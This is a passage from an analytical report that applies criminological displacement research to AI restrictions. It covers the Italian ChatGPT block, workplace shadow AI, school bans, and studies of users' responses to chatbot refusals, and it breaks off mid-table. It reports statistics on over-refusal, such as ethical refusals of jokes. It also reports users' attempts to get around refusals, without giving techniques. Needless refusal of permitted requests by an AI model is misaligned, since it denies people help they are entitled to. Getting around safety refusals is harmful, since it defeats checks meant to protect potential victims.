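Smaller studies can easily miss displacement. Weisburd and Green, in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, argue that conventional evaluations are poorly suited to detecting it, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect. Suppose a measure pushes 40 offences into a surrounding area that normally records 1,000. If offences occur independently, chance alone would typically change that area's count by about 45 from one period to the next, so the displaced offences would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A finding of "no significant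 displacement" may therefore mean only that the study was too small to detect it.

Researchers also have to decide which side effect to look for. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers research published up to March 2021. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure it, and signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely, but the two rates come from different sets of studies, and researchers may be more inclined to measure diffusion where they expect to find it.

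### The weighted displacement quotient

Counting studies cannot show how much of a particular measure's benefit survives. For this, Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, developed the weighted displacement quotient. It needs crime counts from three areas: the target (A), a buffer to which crime would most plausibly move (B), and a control (C) that reflects the general trend. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the quotient is:

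WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the ratio of buffer crime to control crime, and the denominator is the same change for the target. Suppose crime falls from 100 offences to 60 in the target, rises from 50 to 60 in the buffer, and stays at 1,000 in the control. The numerator is then 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, and the quotient is −0.25. The target had 40 fewer offences and the buffer had 10 more, so a quarter of the reduction was displaced and 30 offences were prevented.

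The table keeps the same fall in the target and varies what happens in the buffer.

| Buffer after (50 before) | Quotient | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | Benefits spread, adding a quarter to the gain |
| 50 | 0 | No displacement or diffusion |
| 60 | −0.25 | A quarter of the gain was displaced |
| 90 | −1 | All of the gain was displaced |
| 110 | −1.5 | The measure was worse than doing nothing |

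A quotient above 0 indicates diffusion, and one above 1 means that the buffer improved more than the target. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved but the measure still reduced the total, and one below −1 means that the measure increased the total. The −1 threshold treats all offences as equally harmful, whereas the µs condition for office rules also allows for a substitute more dangerous than the original.

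The result depends heavily on where the researcher draws the buffer. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, point out that a buffer that is too large includes unrelated crime, while one that is too small misses crime that moved further. The buffer need not touch the target, because an offender from one housing project may cross an industrial district to reach another.

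Ratcliffe and Breen applied the quotient to seven weeks of extra patrols in Camden, New Jersey. From the seven weeks before the operation to the seven weeks after it, the four types of crime they studied fell by 44.4% in the target, 23.8% in the buffer and 8.3% in the rest of the city. The quotient was 0.69, which indicates diffusion.

For single types of crime, however, the quotient sometimes gave nonsensical results. Violent crime fell by 53.8% in the buffer during the operation, yet the quotient was −108.5, which would normally indicate extreme displacement. Violent crime in the target had risen by 7.7%, almost the same as in the rest of the city, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. Vehicle crime produced the opposite error. Both target and buffer did worse than the rest of the city during the operation, but dividing one relative increase by the other gave 2.3, which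 looks like strong diffusion. Bowers and Johnson had advised against interpreting the quotient when the target has not improved.

Ratcliffe later asked the criminologist Andrew Wheeler to calculate confidence intervals for the quotient, which would show how much of a result could be due to chance. Wheeler, in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that this is impossible. The two of them proposed a difference instead, which avoids division and uses a separate control area for the buffer:

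WDD = (change in target − change in its control) + (change in buffer − change in its control)

In the example above, with both controls steady, the difference is −40 + 10 = −30, or 30 fewer offences. If the counts vary like independent random events (a Poisson distribution), the standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts. Suppose the target's control stays at 100 and the buffer's at 50. The eight counts then add up to 570, the standard error is about 24, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 77 fewer offences to 17 more. Even with a 40% fall in the target, these counts are too small to establish that total crime fell.

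### Why displacement is often partial

Offenders who lose an opportunity have to put effort into finding another, because they need to learn where the new targets are, how to reach them and how to get away. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a "familiarity decay", in which offenders become less likely to move to a place the further it is from the areas they know. Most offenders also prefer methods they have used before. Even a determined offender who eventually finds a substitute may commit fewer crimes while looking for it.

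Many offenders who are blocked do not look for another target. Bennett and Wright (1984), in *Burglars on Burglary*, asked burglars what they did when something prevented a break-in, and only 43% said they would seek another target. In London, street closures and intensive policing broke up a street prostitution market, and researchers found that many of the women gave up the trade instead of moving. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, they had done it because it was an easy way to earn money, and the closures and policing made it harder.

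Some offences depend on an opportunity that has no close equivalent. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies there fell with no sign of a shift to bank robbery or other kinds. Robbing someone who has just withdrawn cash takes little skill, while robbing a bank takes planning and carries much greater risk. Other offenders can also prevent displacement, as when a rival group controls the corner that drug dealers would move to.

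Offenders may adapt and still commit less crime. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004), in *Closing off opportunities for crime*, studied gates that blocked the alleys behind houses in Liverpool. Burglars increasingly got in through the front or by other routes, but burglary in the area fell substantially. The remaining routes were evidently worse for many burglars.

### Household gas in Britain

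Suicide is a harder test than burglary because we might most expect displacement to be complete there. Other methods remain available when one is removed, and someone who wants to die might seem certain to use one of them.

Until the 1960s, most British homes used gas made from coal, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually replaced it with less toxic gas made from oil, and then with natural gas from the North Sea. They did so mainly for economic reasons, not to prevent suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that 5,714 people died by suicide in England and Wales in 1963, 2,368 of them from domestic gas. In 1975, 3,693 people died by suicide, 23 of them from domestic gas.

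Deaths from gas therefore fell by 2,345, while deaths from all other methods rose by 324, from 3,346 to 3,670. If all 324 were people who would otherwise have used gas, about 14% of the reduction was displaced. The share could be higher if deaths from other methods would otherwise have fallen. But suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time, which makes a large fall less plausible. Clarke and Mayhew attribute the drop in total suicides mainly to the change in the gas supply.

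A suicidal crisis often passes, so removing one method can save a life even if other methods remain. The change was also unusually hard to get around because it reached every home on the network and nobody could keep a supply of the old gas.

### From streets to software

Several of the reasons why displacement is partial are weaker for software. A burglar has to scout a new neighbourhood, but a blocked AI user may only need to download another model or open another company's website. Most chatbots work similarly, so the user's existing skills carry over. Substitutes also become easier to find once one person has found an adequate one and can send others a link. And unlike coal gas, a model that people have already downloaded stays in use after its developer changes what it supplies.

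Restrictions still offer some protection, because the strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware and casual users may not look for a substitute. The Bogotá result suggests less optimism about fraudsters and professional hackers, whose financial motive outlasts a single blocked attempt. Police can also arrest a persistent offender, but someone whose account is closed by one company can open another elsewhere.

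Many successful crime measures also protect the target. An alley gate makes a house harder to reach no matter what tools the burglar carries. A refusal by one AI model removes one tool without protecting the target, so it works only to the extent that the other tools are worse. Fixing the software an attacker wants to exploit is more like installing the gate.

The greatest difficulty is measurement. An AI provider that sees harmful requests fall from 100 to 60 knows the count for its target area but usually not for the buffer, so the quotient could be anywhere from above 0 to below −1. Criminologists face a milder form of this problem when offenders switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes.

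Officials recorded suicides by every method, so Clarke and Mayhew could see from the total that lives had been saved, even without knowing what each person did when the old gas disappeared. No comparable total exists for most kinds of AI misuse. Police and banks record some fraud, for example, but many victims never report it, and the records seldom show whether the offender used AI.

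## Bans on AI tools by a country, employers and schools

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order against OpenAI on 31 March 2023 because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored the service four weeks later, on 28 April. Because the block was sudden and neighbouring countries did not copy it, researchers could compare people who lost the tool with similar people who kept it.

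A ban on a whole tool stops harmless and harmful uses alike. The Garante was mainly trying to change OpenAI's behaviour, and the block gave it leverage. Its statement of 12 April, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), set conditions for restoring the service in Italy. OpenAI had to explain how it processed data, let people object to the use of their data for training, correct or erase false personal information, and ask new users whether they were adults. DW reported that the service returned after OpenAI changed its disclosures and gave users some rights to opt out. The block therefore achieved part of its purpose, regardless of how many Italians got around it in the meantime.

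In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a separate order that the authority had issued against OpenAI in 2024. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged privacy violations.

### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Within three weeks of the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had measured its effect on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italy with Austria and France using a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in unaffected places from the change in the affected one:

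effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (control after − control before)

Their best-known result is that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. The figure covers only releases (versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to install) by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day, 2.4% of these users made a release. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1.0 point in Italy, so the estimated effect is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2 points, half of 2.4.

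The estimate is imprecise because releases are rare. Its standard error of 0.5 points is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to about 90%. Broader measures of activity, such as the number of code changes users submitted, showed no statistically significant effect, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. The effect on releases had disappeared by the third working day.

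Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the block. They combined data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block, a method called synthetic control. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, were 52 points above the estimate on Google's relative scale of 0 to 100. The gap averaged 21 points over the week. One type of connection to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Bocconi University cites reports of a 400% increase in VPN downloads.

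These figures show that interest in workarounds rose quickly, but not how many people reached ChatGPT. They cover the whole country, so they cannot show what the programmers did. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that output fell because people spent time on workarounds instead of work. The timing fits, but they had no data linking individual programmers' output to time spent on workarounds.

### Which findings survive

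A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, and the 50% fall is no longer among their main results.

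The effects now seemed to depend on experience. Among people with newer accounts, the chance of doing any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by about 10% for two days, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. People with older accounts closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the improvement in newer users' work was statistically significant, but the decline in closed issues was not.

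Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it often gave wrong answers that they could not recognise. They cite a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and readers overlooked those errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have distracted beginners. The first explanation depends on how unreliable the model was in early 2023, so it is a poor guide to the effect of blocking a current one.

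A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. It analysed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks that included the whole block. Output fell by 6.4% while ChatGPT was unavailable, then returned to its earlier level. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined most recently, and had not fully recovered four weeks after the service came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

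| Study | GitHub users | Period compared | All users | Newer users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Two working days before and after | Releases down about 50% among users with an organisation; no clear change in other measures | No significant change in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and after | No significant change in output | More output, of better quality |
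| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% during the block | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period studied in Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues themselves estimate an 8% fall in the first week, which includes the four days in the 2024 paper. The studies also use different comparison countries, measures of output and definitions of inexperienced, and any of these differences might matter. The longer study is the better guide to the harm from a ban that lasts for weeks, but the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

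Kreitmeir and Raschky report a rise in searches for workarounds in both papers, although they now call the evidence "tentative". They no longer claim that the block halved programmers' output. A loss of a few per cent is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Bonabi and colleagues.

### How much use the block prevented

A fall in output does not reveal how many people got around the block. Suppose a share u of programmers relied on ChatGPT, a share b of those found a way to keep using it, and each of the others lost a fraction d of their output. The average loss is then:

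average loss = u × (1 − b) × d

The estimate by Bonabi and colleagues fits both a block that most users obeyed and one that most users evaded. If 40% relied on ChatGPT, 20% of those got around the block, and the other users lost a fifth of their output, the average loss is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 6.4%. If 80% relied on it and 60% of those got around the block, the average loss is also 6.4% (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2).

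Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out widespread evasion by looking at the first week alone, when they thought few people would have set up a VPN, and found a similar effect. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so many people had probably got around the block even in that week.

Evidence from another profession suggests that the block did prevent some use. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used AI-text detection software to examine financial analysts' reports. Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI use during the block. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports had shown more signs of AI use, which makes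 an unrelated cause less likely.

Long-standing blocks elsewhere seem to have been much less effective, at least among scientists. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese government also restricts it. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) estimated how many scientists used it anyway. They asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. The early model had recognisable habits, such as overusing "delve". They then applied the classifier to preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication.

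By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where it was legally available. In the first two months after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major rival, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without legal access. The gap opened before the first major Chinese alternative became available to the general public. Bao and colleagues report that a market in accounts and other services for people in blocked countries developed soon after ChatGPT's release.

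The comparison does not show that prohibition increased use. Chinese scientists may have had more reason to use ChatGPT because they often write in a second language. Without the block, they might have used it even more. To account for language, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. This check is sensible, but the countries may differ in other ways, and more than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China. The classifier was also applied only to abstracts, so it would miss scientists who used ChatGPT just for programming or analysis.

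The findings from Italy and China are compatible because a block can reduce use and still leave a lot of it, especially among skilled people who benefit from the tool. Scientists are probably better than most people at getting around a block, and Bao and colleagues warn against assuming that other professions would behave the same way.

### The untested half of the displacement argument

The losses among programmers and analysts support the first premise of the displacement argument, that restrictions burden legitimate users. The Chinese preprints and the searches for VPNs support the second premise, that blocked people look for substitutes.

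These bans provide little evidence on the third premise, that the substitutes are good enough. People who got around the Italian block went back to ChatGPT itself, not to a substitute, and researchers disagree about whether there was anything comparable to switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible during the block. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023 and Claude did not become available in Europe until May 2024, which makes their account more convincing.

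GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, remained available during the block. If many programmers had switched to it, the block should have reduced output less in projects using languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in others. Bonabi and colleagues see no evidence of switching, because the difference is well within the margin of error. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount.

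These studies did not test the fourth premise, that harm through the substitutes is no smaller. The Garante was concerned about personal data, and none of the studies measured how much data Italians handed over before and during the block. People who got around the block gave OpenAI much the same information as before, and perhaps gave some to the operator of the workaround, while people who stopped using ChatGPT gave OpenAI nothing new. The total harm to privacy depended on how many people were in each group, which nobody can work out from the output of programmers.

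### Unapproved AI at work

A national block can be harder to get around at work than elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers prohibit VPNs on their computers and networks, so staff may have needed a private device to avoid the Italian block. This could explain why releases fell only among users who listed an organisation, although that result did not reappear in the later paper.

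Several companies have surveyed employees about shadow AI, the use of AI tools their employer has not approved, with very different results. MarketingProfs reports that 59% of 1,003 employed Americans told Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, that they used such tools. The security company BlackFog put the share at 49% among 2,000 employees in the UK and US, and 1Password, which sells password managers, put it at 27% among 5,200 workers. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees in 12 countries and estimated the share at between a fifth and a third, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

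| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed adults in the US | Using AI tools for work that the employer has not approved | 59% |
| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at companies with over 500 staff | Using AI tools at work that the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 workers | Using unapproved AI tools | 27% |
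| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 staff | Using AI outside the oversight of the IT department | 20–33% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. With random samples of these sizes, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for Cybernews and one for 1Password. The surveys covered different countries and employer sizes, and probably recruited different kinds of people. They also asked about different things, since an IT department may be able to monitor a tool that nobody has formally approved and may know nothing about how staff use an approved one.

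Unapproved AI tools are also often not forbidden. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that in the Cybernews survey, only 10% of employees said their employer strictly prohibited unapproved AI tools. Another 23% said there was no official policy, 16% did not know whether there was one, and 16% said their employer actively encouraged using unapproved tools. Even if everyone working under a prohibition ignored it, they would make up only about one in six of the 59% of employees who use unapproved tools.

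Of the employees who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. That leaves about 25% of all respondents who used such tools without a manager's support, which is close to the figures from 1Password and Lenovo. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that estimates depend heavily on how "unapproved" is defined. If a manager has agreed to a tool and the security team has not, it is unclear whether the employer has approved it.

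Employers will have trouble enforcing a ban that their own leaders ignore, and senior staff are often the least cautious. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of the most senior executives agreed that speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026).

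The sponsors' interests are another reason for caution. BlackFog and 1Password sell security products, and the publicity for the Cybernews survey quotes a manager at nexos.ai, which sells companies a secure AI platform. A high figure helps all three find customers. That incentive may influence which questions a survey includes and which results reach the headline, though it does not make the answers false.

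### Whether an approved tool helps

The earlier research on shadow security suggests that employers could reduce unapproved AI use by offering a good tool of their own, and the surveys give this some support. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if the company provided no approved option.

Giving employees an approved AI tool may not be enough. About half of the employees in the Cybernews survey had one, but Pressat's *The AI approval paradox* reports that only 33% of those using an approved tool said it fully met their needs. BlackFog found that 34% of its respondents used the free version of a product their company had approved, apparently outside the company's own subscription.

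Each of the four surveys describes a single moment, so none shows what a ban or an approved tool changed. None compares an employer before and after a new rule with a similar employer that kept its old one. Comparing companies with and without bans could also mislead. A bank may ban chatbots because it holds sensitive data or has already had a leak, and it would then face more risk than other companies whether or not the ban worked.

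Unapproved use of AI tools creates opportunities for harm. In the Cybernews survey, three-quarters of people who used unapproved tools said they had shared possibly sensitive information with those tools, most often employee or customer data, or internal documents. Journal of Accountancy also cites an IBM report that the average data breach costs $670,000 more when it involves unapproved AI than when it involves approved AI. If unapproved use causes that difference, employees who switch from an approved tool to a hidden one make each breach more expensive.

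In the model of circumvention, that would mean a higher µ, the relative damage from a workaround. A ban could still reduce total harm if enough employees stopped using AI instead of moving to private accounts.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the US announced bans on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

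Italy had blocked one product, but the school districts have restricted a whole category, so a student who switches to another chatbot is still breaking the rule. Schools can control their own computers and networks much more easily than a phone or laptop at home, so they may be able to enforce the ban in the classroom but have to rely largely on students and parents for homework. If students use the same chatbot for the same assignments a few hours later, the ban has moved that use to another time and place.

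Age checks by AI companies may not help much with this. When the Garante let ChatGPT return to Italy, it first required only that users declare their age, and gave OpenAI until the end of September 2023 to introduce a system that could exclude children under 13. A child can get past an age declaration by entering a false age. Even a reliable check at 13 would not exclude older students in Los Angeles.

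Compliance is also hard to measure. Teachers could run homework through commercial AI detectors, but Bao and colleagues found that two popular ones, GPTZero and ZeroGPT, missed much of the text that ChatGPT had modified, though they seldom flagged human writing as AI. These tests used scientific abstracts and an early model, so the error rates may differ for schoolwork and current systems. If detectors also miss a lot of AI-written homework, a fall in flagged essays could mean students had stopped using AI or had become better at hiding it.

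Student surveys have a different weakness, because a ban gives students a reason to deny using AI. Anonymity would reduce this problem but not remove it. The results would be more useful if researchers had also asked the same questions before the ban and in districts without one.

Schools are most concerned that students may learn less if AI does their work, and supervised exams are a good way to measure that loss, whether or not students admit to using AI at home. Bonabi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which learners who had studied with a language model did significantly worse in a later exam without it. New York's ban stops at the end of middle school, so researchers could compare changes in exam results between younger and older students there, then make the same comparison in districts without a ban. If results improved only for students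 under the ban, the ban would be doing some good even if many of them still used a chatbot in the evening.

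## What people do after a chatbot refuses

A refusal blocks a single request, whereas a ban takes away the whole tool. After a refusal, the person can ask again, give up, or take the request to another chatbot. The provider can see repeat requests in its own logs, but it can seldom tell whether someone gave up or went elsewhere. It could learn more by refusing at random, but it would have to answer some risky requests that its model would normally decline. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, obtained similar evidence from existing conversations.

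### A natural experiment in old conversations

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. In one set of logs, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a made-up episode of an animated series. The model refused nine times and answered once. Chance largely decided which conversation got the answer, so comparing what users do next in such cases can show the effect of the refusal itself.

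Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. Identical requests are too rare to give precise results, so the main method also compares requests that merely resemble each other. Software converts each opening message into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and a moderation filter adds a risk score. The analysis keeps only messages with a score above 0.01, where most refusals occur. It then estimates the effect on the people the model refused:

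effect = share who continued after the refusal − share who would have continued after an answer

Nobody can observe the second share directly, so a statistical model predicts it from answered conversations with similar content and risk, then corrects the prediction using what those users actually did. The correction gives more weight to answered conversations that the chatbot was more likely to have refused. Each conversation's weight is e/(1 − e), where e is the estimated chance of refusal, so the weight is 1 when e is 0.5 and about 0.11 when e is 0.1.

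Without this adjustment, refusals can seem to drive away many more people than they do. Suppose 1,000 people make mild requests and 1,000 make risky ones. After an answer, 50% of the mild group and 20% of the risky group continue, and a refusal lowers both figures by three percentage points. The model refuses 10% of the mild requests and 70% of the risky ones. Of the 800 people it refuses, 166 continue (about 21%), compared with 510 of the 1,200 it answers (about 43%). Refusals cause only three points of this gap of almost 22 points. The rest exists because the people it refuses are more likely to leave anyway.

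Something similar happened with Koala-13b, an early open chatbot. The raw gap was 21 points, but the adjusted estimate was about three, which could be due to chance.

### How many people leave

The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from 2023 on a demonstration website for comparing models. WildChat contains conversations with a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models, and those used here date from 2023 to mid-2025. Kireyev studied 15 models, four of them with two groups of users, making 19 combinations of model and user group. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate, and in seven of these a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who continued.

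| Model | Users | Change in share who continued (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky requests | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky requests | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky requests | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general sample | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
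| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

Even the smallest of these drops matters, because few people continue such conversations anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that about 10% of the users in the last row would have continued after an answer, while about 7% continued after a refusal. Across the seven estimates, a refusal made people roughly a quarter to a half less likely to continue.

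The other six estimates showed no distinguishable effect, but some were much more precise than others. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini runs from −0.7 to +0.3 points, so any average effect was very small. The interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo runs from −5.9 to +22.2 points, so the effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

The loss of users after a refusal appears to shrink across the three GPT-4 versions, from 17.4 points to 9.8. This isn't good evidence that users are getting used to refusals, because the intervals overlap and the users differed between versions. GPT-4o lost more users per refusal in the general sample than among risky requests, so the loss seems to depend partly on who is asking.

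The method also requires a model that sometimes answers the requests it usually refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, often so predictably that little random variation remained. The effect of the strictest policies may therefore be the hardest to measure.

### People who keep trying

Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. The figure was also 78% across all 13 combinations, where 58% of the messages repeated or rephrased the request and 20% tried to get around the refusal. Only 6.5% of the messages that followed an answer were such attempts. Some GPT-3.5 Turbo users who persisted eventually got what the model had refused.

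These percentages describe only the people who stayed, and most people left. In the GPT-4 Turbo group from January 2024, about 79 of every 100 refused conversations ended and 21 continued. If the overall pattern held there, about 17 of those 21 continued with another attempt. If one in ten of the people who left took the request to another tool, about eight requests moved. If nine in ten did, about 71 moved. Refusals would mostly work in the first case and mostly fail in the second, and Kireyev's data cannot distinguish the two.

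A person may also abandon one conversation and ask the same model again in another. In the largest group, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. An abandoned conversation therefore does not necessarily mean that the person stopped using the chatbot or switched to a rival.

The people in these collections were often enthusiasts and testers, all wrote in English, and most of the models are now several generations old. The results show that a refusal can drive people away, but the effect could differ considerably in size on a current consumer product. The comparison also assumes that the content and risk score account for everything that influenced both the refusal and the user's next step. A hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn six of the 13 estimates, but a weaker one could overturn the others.

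### Choosing a less strict model

Data on people choosing between chatbots come closer to measuring substitution. On the website LMArena, a user enters a request, sees answers from two chatbots and votes for the better one. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses these votes to estimate a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick. The model covers both whether people make risky requests and which chatbot they prefer, given that it may refuse.

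One paper found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but refused more often. This left room for weaker open models to compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a user values a proprietary model's answer at 10, an open model's answer at 6 and a refusal at 0. If the proprietary model refuses a share r of risky requests, its expected value on those requests is 10(1 − r), so an open model that never refuses becomes the better choice once r exceeds 0.4. If both must refuse the same share, the open model loses its only advantage. Its expected value falls to 6(1 − r), and the proprietary model is better at any r below 1.

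This evidence supports the displacement argument's premise that blocked people look for substitutes, but weakens its premise that the substitutes are good enough. Votes cannot show whether the substitutes do less harm, because a model whose answers people like less may still give a criminal the detail they need.

A uniform policy would reduce displacement by removing the permissive alternative, but it would also reduce competition to some extent. The policy would have to apply even to open-weight models that users have altered.

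LMArena displays the alternative next to the refusal, which makes it unusually easy to find. Elsewhere, a person has to look for another model and perhaps pay for it. Software developers can switch more easily on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one connection. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis (Lisk, 2026), uses OpenRouter data to estimate demand for competing models. The thesis is not about refusals, but a service like OpenRouter could check whether customers send a refused request to a different model, which Kireyev's logs don't show.

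### How refusals fare in votes

People who vote on chatbot answers dislike refusals, particularly those that give moral or safety reasons. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Pasch separated ethical refusals from technical ones, such as a model saying it has no access to current prices, and from answers that come with a caveat.

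| Response | Share of all responses | Wins overall | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87% | 36% | |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1% | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 6% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 3% | 8% | 4% |

Answers with an ethical caveat won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. They seem to do better overall than ordinary answers only because they often competed against refusals. Users were evidently willing to accept a warning if they also got some help.

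OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag 70% of the requests that chatbots refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were for things such as jokes or help cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of votes on unflagged requests and 11% on flagged ones, so users objected somewhat less when the danger was clearer. The 70% does not measure over-refusal, however, because a filter can miss a dangerous request that contains no alarming words.

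Votes record what the person asking wants. Someone seeking help with fraud will vote against a refusal, and the potential victims have no vote. Satisfaction can be a poor guide even for harmless questions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. These refusals expressed a lack of knowledge rather than a safety concern, but a company that trains its models on user approval could face the same problem with both kinds of refusal.

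Explanations helped in that experiment only when refusals were rare. The wording of a refusal also matters, but polite wording cannot make frequent refusals popular.

### Safe completions

A developer can also have its chatbot give partial help. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on chatbot responses, found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and most mildly to partial compliance. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people judged the response to be, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

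OpenAI built partial help into GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse. This worked badly for dual-use requests, which may have a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, the older model o3 gave full technical details when asked about igniting fireworks, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

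Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In a second stage, it receives a reward for each response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers useful alternatives. The numbers below are illustrative.

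| Response to a dual-use request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
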